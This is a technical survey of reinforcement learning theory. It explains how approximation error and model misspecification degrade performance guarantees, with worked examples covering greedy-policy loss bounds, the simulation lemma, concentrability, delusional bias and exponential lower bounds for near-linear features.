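# Why reinforcement learning guarantees degrade under approximation error and model misspecification, and what non-parametric analyses offer

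## Background: learning to act with an approximate model class

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn, from trial and error or from recorded experience, to choose actions that earn a high total reward over time. Much of its theory consists of guarantees that, after a certain number of interactions, the agent's behavior will with high probability come within a stated distance of the best possible. Most assume that the agent's class of candidate models or value functions contains the true one, which is rarely the case in practice. A small error in the class leads to only small errors in ordinary prediction problems, but it can lead to far larger ones in reinforcement learning.

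### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a) for each action in each state, and the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose a machine is either good or worn, and each day an operator either runs it or repairs it. Running a good machine earns 1 and leaves it with a 50% chance of being worn the next morning. Running a worn machine earns 0.4, and it stays worn. A repair earns nothing that day, and the machine is good the next morning.

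A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value function V^π(s) is the expected total reward from state s onward, and its Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected total reward when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. V* and Q* are the same quantities for the best policy. The horizon H is the number of steps over which rewards count. If the MDP is known, we can compute V* by working backwards from the last day. Repair is pointless on that day, so a good machine is worth 1 and a worn one 0.4. With two days left, running a worn machine gives a total of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 and repairing it gives 0 + 1 = 1, so repairing is better.

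| Days left | V*(good) | V*(worn) | Best action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | run |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1 | repair |
| 3 | 2.35 | 1.7 | repair |

Each row comes from the one above it by a single operation, the Bellman operator T. It turns a guess f about the value of tomorrow's actions into a value for today's:

(T f)(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[max over a′ of f(s′,a′)].

Problems with no final step use a discount factor γ below 1, which multiplies the second term so that a reward t steps away is weighted by γ^t. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), or 100 steps when γ = 0.99. As Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) explain in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, applying the discounted operator to any two functions shrinks the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size, so applying it repeatedly converges to Q* from any starting guess.

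A learner does not know r or P and must estimate what it needs from data. Theorists measure its success in two ways. Sample complexity is the number of interactions it needs before it can output, with high probability, a policy within some tolerance α of the optimum. Regret is the total reward it loses while learning, which is the sum over all episodes of the gap between V* and the value of the policy it used. Regret suits settings where occasional mistakes are tolerable. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2026) gives clinical trials as an example where they are not tolerable and a sample complexity guarantee is preferable.

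For small problems both questions have nearly complete answers. With S states, A actions and a generative model (a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the learner names), Chi and colleagues report that about SA/((1−γ)³α²) samples are enough and that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can succeed with fewer. The best achievable regret over K episodes is of order √(SAH³K). Both bounds grow with SA, the number of state-action pairs, which can be very large. A plant with 50 such machines and a crew that can repair at most one a day has 2^50 states and 51 actions, or more than 10^16 pairs. No learner will visit them all, so it must generalize from the pairs it has seen to the ones it has not.

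### Function classes and their errors

Function approximation means choosing a class of candidates in advance and searching only within it. A value-based class contains guesses at Q* or at the Q-functions of policies, a model-based class contains guesses at the rewards and transition probabilities, and a policy-based class contains policies. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, points out that taking the greedy policy for each member turns any model class or value class into a policy class of the same size, but one cannot do the reverse. Policy-based learning therefore requires the weakest assumptions about the environment.

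The simplest classes are linear. The learner has a feature map φ(s,a) that turns each state-action pair into d numbers, and the class consists of all weighted sums φ(s,a)·θ. Such a class is *realizable* when it contains the true function.

Realizability can fail even in a problem with two machines and one repair crew. Suppose the features are a constant and an indicator for each machine being worn, so d = 3. On the last day, the true value is 2 minus 0.6 for each worn machine, which is exactly linear. With two days left, the true value is 3.4 when both machines are good, 2.7 when one is worn and 1.8 when both are. Because the crew can repair only one machine, the second worn machine lowers the value by more (0.9) than the first (0.7), and no weighted sum of the features can express that difference. The linear function with the smallest maximum error is 3.45 minus 0.8 for each worn machine,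 which is off by 0.05 in every state.

That 0.05 is the misspecification error ε: the distance from the true function f* to the best member of the class F, measured by the largest error over all states and actions,

ε = min over f in F of max over (s,a) of |f(s,a) − f*(s,a)|.

One can instead average the error over a distribution of states and actions. This average is never larger than the worst-case error and is often much smaller, but it reflects only the errors at states and actions that the distribution covers. For a model-based class, the error is the distance between predicted and true transition probabilities, and it matters whether one bounds the error in each probability separately or the total error over all next states.

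Reinforcement learning often needs more than realizability. Many algorithms follow the same steps as the backward calculation in the table, in that they fit a function, apply the Bellman operator to it using data, fit the result, and repeat. Each fit has its own target, and the class should contain all of them. *Bellman completeness* is the assumption that T f lies in F whenever f does. The inherent Bellman error is the largest distance from T f to the class, max over f in F of min over g in F of ‖g − T f‖. In the two-machine plant it is at least 0.05, because applying T to the linear last-day value gives 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8, and every linear function misses at least one of these by 0.05 or more.

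Without completeness, realizability does not guarantee that repeated fitting converges. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, recall a 1996 result of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy that this fitting can diverge even with infinite data, exact optimization and a one-dimensional linear class that contains the true value function. In a two-state example, the single feature equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, every reward is zero, and both states lead to the second. The true value is zero everywhere, which the class captures with θ = 0. From any other θ, the Bellman target is 2γθ in both states, and a least-squares fit that weights the states equally gives the new coefficient 1.2γθ. At γ = 0.9 the coefficient grows by 8% a round, and after 50 rounds it is about 47 times its starting value.

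In the same process, the class that contains only the zero function is complete, but adding the multiples of the feature makes it incomplete. Enlarging a class therefore never increases ε for a given target, but it can increase the inherent Bellman error, a point that both Jiang and Xie and Li stress. One well-studied way to secure completeness is to assume a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The Bellman operator then maps every function, even one outside the class, to a linear one. Linear Bellman completeness is strictly more general, according to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026), and also covers the linear quadratic regulator of control theory.

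Recent work still tends to state its assumptions in worst-case form. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), which studies agents penalized for deviating from a reference policy, assumes that for each Bellman target the algorithm encounters, the class contains a function within a fixed distance of it at every state and action. This is weaker than requiring the same for the Bellman targets of every function in the class. The paper contrasts its assumption with other recent conditions that control the error only on the distributions that relevant policies visit.

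### The benchmark from supervised learning

How much harm should a misspecification of ε do? Ordinary regression gives a natural standard. Draw n inputs from a distribution P, observe the target at each, fit a linear function of d features by least squares, and test it on fresh inputs from the same P. Under mild conditions, as Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) note in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, the mean squared error is of order

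d/n + ε².

The first term vanishes as data accumulate. The second remains, multiplied only by a constant. For noisy data, a textbook theorem of Györfi and co-authors, restated in *Linear predictor on linearly-generated data with missing values* (2020), gives a bound of order d(1+log n)/n plus 8 times the smallest mean squared error that any linear function achieves. The factor of 8 does not depend on the dimension, but because it exceeds 1, a bound of this type does not show that the fitted function ever becomes as good as the best linear one, as *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) observes. *Random design analysis of ridge regression* (2011) remarks that the approximation error has no effect on the expected excess over the best linear fit when the test inputs are the training inputs.

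The benchmark holds because some function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, so its mean squared error under P is at most ε². With unlimited data, least squares finds the function in the class with the smallest mean squared error under P, so its error is also at most ε². With n samples, estimating d coefficients adds about d/n. If d = 100 and ε = 0.05, the total is 0.01 + 0.0025 for 10,000 samples and 0.0001 + 0.0025 for a million. For a million samples, the typical error is the square root of this total, about 0.051. The guarantee degrades gracefully, meaning that the typical error settles at ε as n grows, and halving ε halves it.

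### Why an agent loses this protection

The argument used the same P for fitting and testing. Suppose the plant's records come from a period of good maintenance, when both machines were worn on only 1% of days and the other three states were equally common. Least squares with unlimited data then fits those three states almost perfectly and misses the both-worn value by about 0.18. Its root mean squared error under the records is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for the evenly spread fit, so it is the better fit for the records. But an agent whose policy lets the machines run down will spend its time in the both-worn state, where the fit is bad.

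Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this misspecification amplification. Let C be the largest ratio between the test and training probabilities of any input. They prove that the squared error of least squares on the test distribution can reach essentially Cε², even with infinite data and a class of two functions. One function is off by ε everywhere. The other is exact except on a region with training probability 1/C, where it is off by slightly less than √C·ε. Least squares selects the second function because its training error is slightly lower, but the test distribution lies entirely in the region where that function is wrong. With C = 100 and ε = 0.05, its error there is just under 0.5. The amplification is partly due to least squares itself, and they construct another estimator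 that avoids it when C is finite.

A reinforcement learner faces this shift because its data depend on its policy, which changes as it learns. The distribution that matters most is the one the optimal policy would generate, which the agent does not know. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) attribute their negative results to not knowing on which distribution to make the error small, even though their assumptions permit efficient supervised learning when the data distribution is fixed.

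The agent then chooses the action with the highest estimated reward. Suppose there are 100 actions, 99 of which have a reward of 0.6 and exact estimates, while the last has a reward of 0.2 and an estimate of 0.7. The mean squared error over the actions is 0.5²/100 = 0.0025, the same ε² as before, but the agent picks the last action and loses 0.4. Choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates, so a small average error doesn't ensure a good choice. A bound on the largest error does limit the loss, because if every estimate is within η of the truth, the chosen action is at most 2η worse than the best. But the regression benchmark controls only the mean error, and Lattimore and colleagues warn that the maximum behaves quite differently.

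### Three kinds of degradation

Guarantees in reinforcement learning differ from the benchmark in three ways. The first is that their error bounds include a factor of the horizon, 1/(1−γ). If a function f violates the Bellman equation for a policy by at most ε at each state and action, then f is within ε/(1−γ) of that policy's true Q-function, by a classical bound that Jiang and Xie quote. At γ = 0.99, a violation of 0.05 can become an error of 5 in the Q-function, whose values range from 0 to 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

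The second kind of factor depends on the dimension d. Lattimore and colleagues study the single-step problem of finding a good action among very many, and prove that a learner who tries only a few well-chosen actions can get within a constant times ε√d of the best. With 100 features, that is ten times worse than the benchmark. Both kinds are approximation factors, which multiply ε in the final guarantee however much data the agent collects. In regret bounds, they scale a term that grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

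The third is a jump in sample complexity. A good policy exists and the features describe its value well, but finding it takes a number of trials exponential in the horizon or the dimension. Du and colleagues show that this can happen once ε exceeds a threshold of order √(H/d), even when the agent knows the transition probabilities but not the rewards.

One way to reduce ε is to enlarge the class. With a fixed list of features, this increases d, which raises the sample complexity and any factor that depends on the dimension. Non-parametric classes, which have no fixed number of parameters, might avoid this trade-off if their guarantees depend on something other than d, such as the information gain of a kernel. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *Bilinear Classes*, suggest that this regime "may provide additional flexibility" to avoid the worst of the degradation. It remains to be determined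 whether a richer class removes the amplification or only reduces the ε being amplified.

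## Acting greedily on a slightly wrong value function: errors multiplied by the horizon

The horizon can multiply an error even when the agent has nothing left to learn about its environment. Suppose an agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities exactly, but the problem is too large to solve. It relies instead on an estimate V̂ that is within ε of the optimal value V* in every state, and it acts greedily: in state s it takes the action with the largest r(s,a) + γE[V̂(s′)]. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that this policy, π̂, satisfies

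V*(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ) in every state s.

Their result tightened a bound in Dimitri Bertsekas's 1987 textbook by a factor of γ. It also answered a concern at the time that small errors in a function approximator might cause arbitrarily bad behavior.

The proof looks at the state z where the loss is largest. Let a be the optimal action there and b the greedy one, and write E_a and E_b for averages over the next state after each. Since the agent chose b,

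r(z,a) + γE_a[V̂] ≤ r(z,b) + γE_b[V̂].

Replacing V̂ by V* changes each side by at most γε. The left side then becomes V*(z), so

V*(z) ≤ r(z,b) + γE_b[V*] + 2γε.

The greedy policy's own value is V^π̂(z) = r(z,b) + γE_b[V^π̂]. Subtract it from both sides and write L for the loss V* − V^π̂:

L(z) ≤ 2γε + γE_b[L] ≤ 2γε + γL(z).

The last step holds because no state has a larger loss than z. Solving for L(z) gives the bound. Each decision adds at most 2γε to the loss, and summing these discounted losses over time gives the factor 1/(1−γ).

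At γ = 0.99 the approximation factor is 198, so an ε of 0.05 can lower the greedy policy's value by as much as 9.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible value is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing once ε passes 0.51. For an agent that estimates Q* instead of V*, the bound is 2ε/(1−γ), which is slightly larger because the errors are in the values of current actions rather than next states, so γ doesn't discount them. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) extends the bound to agents that consider risk as well as average reward, with the same factor of 2γ/(1−γ).

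### Two states that attain the bound

State 2 is absorbing and gives zero reward. In state 1, the agent can move to state 2 for zero reward or stay for a reward of −2γε. Moving is optimal, so V* is 0 in both states. Suppose the estimated value is +ε in state 1 and −ε in state 2.

| Action in state 1 | True value, if optimal afterwards | Value under the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| move to state 2 | 0 | 0 + γ(−ε) = −γε |
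| stay | −2γε | −2γε + γ(+ε) = −γε |

The actions tie. An agent that breaks the tie by staying faces the same tie at the next step, so it keeps staying and loses 2γε at every step, for a discounted total of 2γε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, it loses 0.099 per step and 9.9 in total. The example doesn't depend on the tie. If the penalty for staying is slightly less than 2γε, the agent strictly prefers to stay, and its total loss can still be arbitrarily close to the bound.

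*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) calls the bound "not tight in general". That is fair for most individual problems, but the example shows that no smaller factor holds for all of them.

The loss in the example is large because staying is worse than moving by exactly 2γε, the most that an error of ε can cost in one decision, and because staying returns the agent to the state where it made the mistake. If the best action beat every other by more than 2γε in every state, the greedy policy would be optimal and the loss would be zero. With continuous actions there is no such gap, because some actions are always nearly as good as the best. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) shows that the shape of the value function can limit the loss instead. If moving a distance x away from the best action lowers the true value by at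 least gx² and changes the estimate's error by at most Λx, then the greedy action must satisfy gx² ≤ Λx, so the loss from one decision is at most Λ²/g. With Λ = 0.05 and g = 1, that is 0.0025.

### Approximate value iteration

The bound takes V̂ as given. In practice V̂ usually comes from repeated backups, each with an error of its own. Approximate value iteration computes

v_{k+1} = T v_k + e_{k+1},

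where T is the Bellman operator and e_{k+1} is the error made in fitting the result, at most ε in any state. Here ε measures the error of a single backup. If the learner fits each target as closely as its class allows, ε is at most the inherent Bellman error.

Because T shrinks distances by γ, the distance from v_k to V* obeys

‖V* − v_k‖ ≤ γ‖V* − v_{k−1}‖ + ε.

In the long run it is therefore at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). Acting greedily on a function with that error multiplies it by 2γ/(1−γ), and the total loss is at most

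2γε/(1−γ)².

One factor of the horizon arises because errors accumulate in the value function, and the other because the greedy policy can act on those errors at every step. At γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the error in each backup by 2γ/(1 − γ)² = 19,800. To guarantee a loss of at most 10 when values range from 0 to 100, every backup would have to be accurate to about 0.0005.

Approximate policy iteration estimates the value of its current policy to within ε, then acts greedily on the estimate. It has the same bound for a slightly different reason. Each new policy can be worse than the last by up to 2γε/(1−γ), and these losses accumulate over rounds.

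Many analyses arrived at the constant 2γ/(1−γ)², and practitioners commonly thought it too pessimistic. A textbook example by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis shows that policy iteration can attain it, and *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) shows that value iteration can attain it in the same process. The states form a chain. State 1 is absorbing and gives zero reward, and in each later state i the agent can move to i−1 with zero reward or stay and receive a penalty. In round k, value iteration makes an error of −ε in state k and +ε in state k+1. The next backup multiplies these errors by γ and carries them one state further along the chain, where new errors of the same sign add to them. After k rounds, two neighboring states have errors of opposite sign and size ε(1 + γ + … + γ^{k−1}), and the penalty for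 staying is just large enough to make the two actions tie. This is the two-state example again, with the accumulated error in place of ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is 0.9 after one round, 5.9 after ten and 8.95 after fifty, and it approaches the bound of 9. The construction places its errors by hand, at different states each round, and regression on a fixed function class need not produce such a harmful pattern.

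Scherrer and Lesner also showed how to remove one of the factors of 1/(1−γ). The agent follows the last greedy policy for one step, then the one before it, and so on back through the list before starting again, instead of following the last policy forever. The function v_k is a good estimate of the value of that sequence, since each backup in its computation used the corresponding policy, but it can be a poor estimate of the value of repeating the last policy. Looping over all past policies lowers the bound to 2γε/(1−γ) in the limit. Looping over only the latest 1/(1−γ) of them gives at most 3.164γε/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, this means storing 100 policies and lowering the factor multiplying ε from 19,800 to 313. Part of the amplification therefore comes from repeating a single policy, not from the function class.

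### Planning in a wrong model

A model-based agent has errors in its rewards and transition probabilities instead. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward, and ε_T the largest error in the next-state probabilities after any action, summed over next states. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration, bounds the gap between a policy's true value V and its value V̂ in the model:

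|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²).

To derive it, write both values with the Bellman equation, using P and P̂ for the true and modeled transitions under the policy, and group the difference as

V − V̂ = (r − r̂) + γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂).

The reward term is at most ε_R. In the middle term, the model puts at most ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and each unit of misplaced probability can change the value by up to 1/(1−γ), the largest value any state can have. The last term is at most γ times the largest gap, so solving for that gap divides the other two bounds by 1−γ. The transition error is therefore multiplied by the horizon twice, because an error at one step can affect all future reward and the model can make an error at every step.

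Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, noticed that the recursion overcounts. It charges for a fresh ε_T/2 of misplaced probability at every step, and after enough steps the total exceeds 1. They track instead how much of the true and modeled state distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

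|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1 − γ(1−ε_T/2)).

With exact rewards and γ = 0.99, so that no value exceeds 100, the two bounds compare as follows.

| ε_T | Original simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 4.95 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.05 | 247.5 | 71.2 |

The new bound is exact, as a two-state example shows. In the true environment, one state gives reward 1, the other gives reward 0, and each leads only to itself. In the model, the first state moves to the second with probability ε_T/2, which has the same effect on its value as lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1−ε_T/2). For small errors, the new bound and the lemma's agree to first order, so the loss can grow with the square of the horizon where the lemma is most useful. An agent that plans optimally in the wrong model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may overestimate the value of the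 chosen policy and underestimate that of the best one.

The squared horizon also depends on how rewards add up. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies agents that choose among candidate actions and receive a single final score between 0 and 1. A mistake can then reduce the score by at most 1, and simulating H steps adds an error of at most H times the per-step error. Choosing actions with a predictor that estimates the final score directly, with error at most ε, loses at most 2ε, with no factor of H. This favors direct prediction only if ε stays small as H grows, which the bound doesn't guarantee.

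### From the largest error to the average error

All these bounds need the error to be small everywhere, but least squares makes it small only on average. Munos (2007), in *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, set out to close this gap. His idea was to bound how strongly the dynamics can concentrate the agent on states that are rare in the data. In the form that *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) gives, one picks a distribution ν over states and defines the concentration, or concentrability, coefficient

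C(ν) = max over s, a, s′ of P(s′|s,a)/ν(s′).

If each one-step transition probability is at most C times ν, then so is the state distribution after any positive number of steps under any policy. The mean squared error under each future distribution is therefore at most C times the mean squared error under ν. The loss of approximate value iteration is then at most

2γ/(1−γ)² × √C(ν) × ε_avg,

where ε_avg is the largest root mean squared error of any backup under ν. The average error replaces the largest one, at the price of a factor √C.

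C can be very large. When ν is uniform over N states, C is at most N, and it equals N if at least one action in some state leads to a single next state with certainty. The plant with 50 machines has 2^50 states, and if the crew repairs nothing when every machine is worn, every machine will still be worn the next morning. So C = 2^50, and √C is about 34 million.

With continuous states, C can be infinite. If a pendulum's position and velocity exactly determine its next position and velocity, the next state is a single point, and any smooth density ν assigns that point probability zero. Adding a little noise makes C finite, but C grows as the noise shrinks. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (2016) explicitly allows its coefficient to be infinite, in which case the part of the bound that uses average errors is vacuous and only the terms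 without the coefficient are informative.

Later work weakened the requirement. *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration* (Munos and Szepesvári, 2008) used a discounted average of the concentration over future steps, so that one sharply concentrated step need not make the bound useless. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) replaced the largest density ratio with the average squared ratio. Suppose a policy visits some region 1% of the time, the data visit it 0.01% of the time, and their visit frequencies are proportional everywhere else. The largest ratio is 100, but the average squared ratio under the data is only about 2. With a root mean squared error of 0.05 on the data, the largest ratio limits the policy's mean absolute error to 0.5, and the average squared ratio limits it to 0.07. Farahmand et al. also found that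 errors in later iterations matter more, since each further backup discounts the earlier ones. None of this helps when the policy visits states that the data never include.

### Delusional bias

The bounds so far compare the agent with the optimal policy, but the class may be too limited to express anything close to that policy. Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier (2018) showed in *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* that Q-learning, which adjusts its estimates toward backed-up values after each step, can fail to find even the best policy the class can express.

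Their example has four states in a row and no discounting. Action a2 moves to the next state and, in state 4, earns 2 and ends the episode. Action a1 ends the episode with no reward, except in state 1, where it earns 0.3 and has a 10% chance of leading to state 4. Taking a2 throughout earns 2. But the class has only two parameters, and in states 2 and 3 it gives these values:

| State | Value of a1 | Value of a2 |
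|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | 0 | −θ₁ |

No member of the class can choose a2 in both state 2 and state 3, because that would require θ₁ to be positive in state 2 and negative in state 3. The best policy the class can express takes a1 in state 1 and a2 in state 4, and earns 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

When Q-learning is trained on data from a policy that explores half the time, it settles on a policy that earns only 0.3. A negative θ₁ makes a2 attractive in state 3, so the backup for state 2 uses the value of a2 in state 3, which raises the target for a2 in state 2. Fitting that target pushes θ₁ up, which makes a2 less attractive in state 3 and removes the reason for the high target. The updates end at θ₁ ≈ −0.235, where a2 no longer looks better than a1 even in state 4. Lu and colleagues call this delusional bias. The backup takes a maximum at each state separately, so it relies on combinations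 of actions that no policy in the class can carry out.

The misspecification error here is 2, as large as the best possible return, so the Singh and Yee bound is vacuous. Approximation error alone doesn't explain the loss of 0.2, because Q-learning finds the better policy once it skips the inconsistent backups. Lu and colleagues' general remedy stores each backed-up value with the set of parameters that would justify it, and discards combinations that no parameter satisfies. This takes polynomial time for a table of values with linear greedy policies. *ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) presents a version for deep Q-learning that needs less computation. It penalizes inconsistent targets and searches over several candidate Q-functions.

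Neither more data nor a larger function class removes delusional bias if the class has finite capacity (VC dimension), because there are always some combinations of actions it cannot express. A class that could express every combination would by definition be free of the bias, which is one reason to consider non-parametric classes.

### Predicting sequences one token at a time

A related problem arises when a language model generates a text of H tokens, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Training usually maximizes the log-likelihood of each token given the ones before it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats this training as a form of imitation learning. If the model class contains the true distribution, the paper's bound on the distance between the learned and true distributions over whole sequences has no explicit dependence on H.

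Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied the case where the model class does not contain the true distribution. They measure error by the Hellinger distance between distributions over whole sequences, which bounds the loss in expected reward for any reward between 0 and 1. Let H be the sequence length and ε the distance from the true distribution to the best model in the class. Even with unlimited data, the model that maximizes log-likelihood can have a squared distance of order Hε². The bound on lost reward can therefore be of order √H·ε, and √H is about 32 when H = 1,000.

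A class of two models shows why. Suppose the true text is a run of fair coin flips, except after one prompt in 100,000, when every flip is heads. Model A always predicts a fair coin. Model B is right about the rare prompt but gives heads a probability of 50.18% on every other prompt. For H = 1,000, A loses 0.0069 in expected log-likelihood per sequence, all of it on the rare prompt, and B loses 0.0065, so training selects B. Yet A is wrong on only one prompt in 100,000, while B changes the chance of getting at least 500 heads by about 0.045 on all the others. For H = 10, training still selects B, but the chance of at least five heads changes by only 0.0044, so making the sequence 100 times longer increases the error about tenfold.

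The linear factor has a near-matching upper bound of H log W, where W limits how far any model in the class can underestimate the probability of a token. Without such a limit, maximizing log-likelihood can fail completely even when a good model exists. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that fits the sequence one step at a time must have a factor of order H, even when given the true distribution. But the squared misspecification in their construction is only 2^−H, and they leave open whether a stronger version holds.

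An estimator that compares models on whole sequences does better, achieving a constant factor whatever the length, but it must solve a min-max problem that is impractical for large model classes. For models whose next-token probabilities depend on a linear function of fixed features, a standard cryptographic assumption implies that no efficient algorithm can achieve a constant factor, or even one of order log H. With only two possible tokens, efficient algorithms can reduce the factor from H to about H/K for any fixed K, but they need more computation as K grows.

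## One rewarding leaf in a binary tree: good features and exponentially many samples

The bounds on greedy policies assume an estimate already within ε of the true values. Finding such an estimate can be much harder than using it. Du and colleagues constructed a family of problems in which a linear function can fit each policy's values to within ε, and acting greedily on the right linear function is optimal. Any learner still needs a number of trials exponential in the horizon to find a good policy.

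The environment is a binary tree with H levels. The agent starts at the root and goes left (action a₁) or right (action a₂) at each state, so after H−1 moves it reaches one of 2^(H−1) leaves. One leaf gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. The agent knows everything about the tree except which leaf has the reward. To come within 1/2 of the optimum, its policy must reach that leaf at least half the time.

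Without features, a learner can only try the leaves one after another. Every failed trial returns zero, so any deterministic strategy tries the leaves in a fixed order until it finds the reward. If the reward is equally likely to be at each of k leaves, its average position in that order is (k+1)/2. Lattimore and colleagues show that no randomized strategy improves on this in the worst case.

### Features that fit every possible reward

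Features should help the agent to generalize from the leaves it has tried to the ones it hasn't. Take first the single-step version, a bandit with k actions, of which only x* gives a reward. Suppose each action x has a feature vector φ(x) of length 1, and any two different actions have features whose inner product lies between −ε and ε. Now use the feature of the rewarding action as the weight vector, θ = φ(x*). Then

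φ(x)·θ = 1 if x = x*, and |φ(x)·θ| ≤ ε for every other x.

The true rewards are 1 and 0, so the misspecification error is at most ε.

Exactly orthogonal vectors would require k dimensions, one per action, but nearly orthogonal vectors need far fewer. In the plane, three unit vectors 120 degrees apart have inner products of −1/2, so two features fit three actions with ε = 1/2. In higher dimensions the number of such vectors grows exponentially. By a consequence of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about projecting points into fewer dimensions while nearly preserving their distances, k vectors fit into

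d = 8 ln(k)/ε² dimensions, rounded up.

To prove this, we draw the k vectors at random from the unit sphere. By symmetry, the inner product of any two has the same distribution as the first coordinate of a random unit vector. Its square averages 1/d and, for β ≥ 6, exceeds β/d with probability at most e^(−β/4). Setting β = 8 ln k makes β/d at most ε² and this probability at most 1/k². There are k(k−1)/2 pairs, so with probability above 1/2, every pair has an inner product of at most ε in absolute value.

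For ε = 0.1 and k = 2^100 actions, the formula gives about 55,500 features. Their 55,500 weights reproduce every entry in a table of about 10^30 rewards to within 0.1. But a search still takes about 2^99 queries on average, or some 20 trillion years at a billion queries per second.

The features do not shorten the search. One can draw them before choosing where to put the reward, and they fit all k possible reward functions equally well, so neither the features nor the guarantee that they fit to within ε rules out any action.

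### The value-based theorem

For the full tree, Du and colleagues draw one such vector p_s for each state s. The feature φ(s,a₁) has p_s in its first half and zeros in its second, and φ(s,a₂) has them the other way round. At each level h, only one state-action pair (s_h, a_h) lies on the path to the reward, so every policy π has Q^π = 0 at all other pairs of that level. The weight vector

θ = Q^π(s_h, a_h) · φ(s_h, a_h)

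then fits Q^π at the whole level. It is exact at the pair on the path. At pairs with the other action it gives exactly zero, because the two features share no nonzero coordinates. At pairs with the same action in a different state, it is off by at most ε, because Q^π is at most 1. The class thus fits the values of every policy, which is a stronger property than fitting Q* alone.

A learner that finds a policy within 1/2 of the optimum with probability 0.9 nevertheless needs a number of trajectories of order

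min{2^H, exp(dε²/16)}.

The second term arises because each half of the feature vector has d/2 coordinates, enough for exp(dε²/16) nearly orthogonal vectors. If the tree has more states than that, the proof uses a shorter tree. Setting the two terms equal gives the threshold for ε, which is of order √(H/d).

With 10,000 features and a long horizon, the bound is of order 10^24 trajectories at ε = 0.3 and 7 × 10^10 at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.1 it falls to about 500, and at ε = 0.05 to 5, which is no obstacle. With A actions per state instead of two, A^H replaces 2^H. The bound also applies to any class that contains the linear functions, such as neural networks that take the same features as input, because a larger class fits at least as well and does not shorten the search for the leaf. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) still lists this bound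 as the statistical lower bound for approximately linear values, even for learners with a generative model.

### Why knowing the tree doesn't help

The agent knows which actions lead to which states and can go straight to any leaf, so the obstacle is not exploration in the usual sense of discovering those transitions.

Regression is not enough either. If the agent samples leaves uniformly, the function that is zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 1/2^(H−1), but the optimal policy visits only the leaf where that function is wrong. This is another example of misspecification amplification, with a density ratio of 2^(H−1).

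If ε were zero, the learner could work out every value from d measurements. It would choose d state-action pairs whose features express every other feature as a combination with coefficients between −1 and 1, measure the values there, and extrapolate. If all d values were zero, the value would be zero everywhere. Du and colleagues use this method to prove that a polynomial number of samples suffices when the values of every policy are exactly linear and the agent has a generative model. When ε is positive, each measured value can deviate from the linear function by ε, and the extrapolated value can be wrong by as much as (d+1)ε. With 55,500 features and ε = 0.1, that is about 5,550, so the learner can infer nothing about the remaining leaves from d zeros.

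### Transition probabilities that are almost linear

The model-based theorem has the same bound and uses the same tree. It assumes that there are vectors ψ(s′) for which

|P(s′|s,a) − ψ(s′)·φ(s,a)| ≤ ε for every s, a and s′,

and that the rewards are linear up to ε as well. In the tree, each state s′ below the root has exactly one parent and one action that lead to it, and setting ψ(s′) equal to the feature of that pair satisfies the condition. The inner product is 1 for the true next state and at most ε in size for every other.

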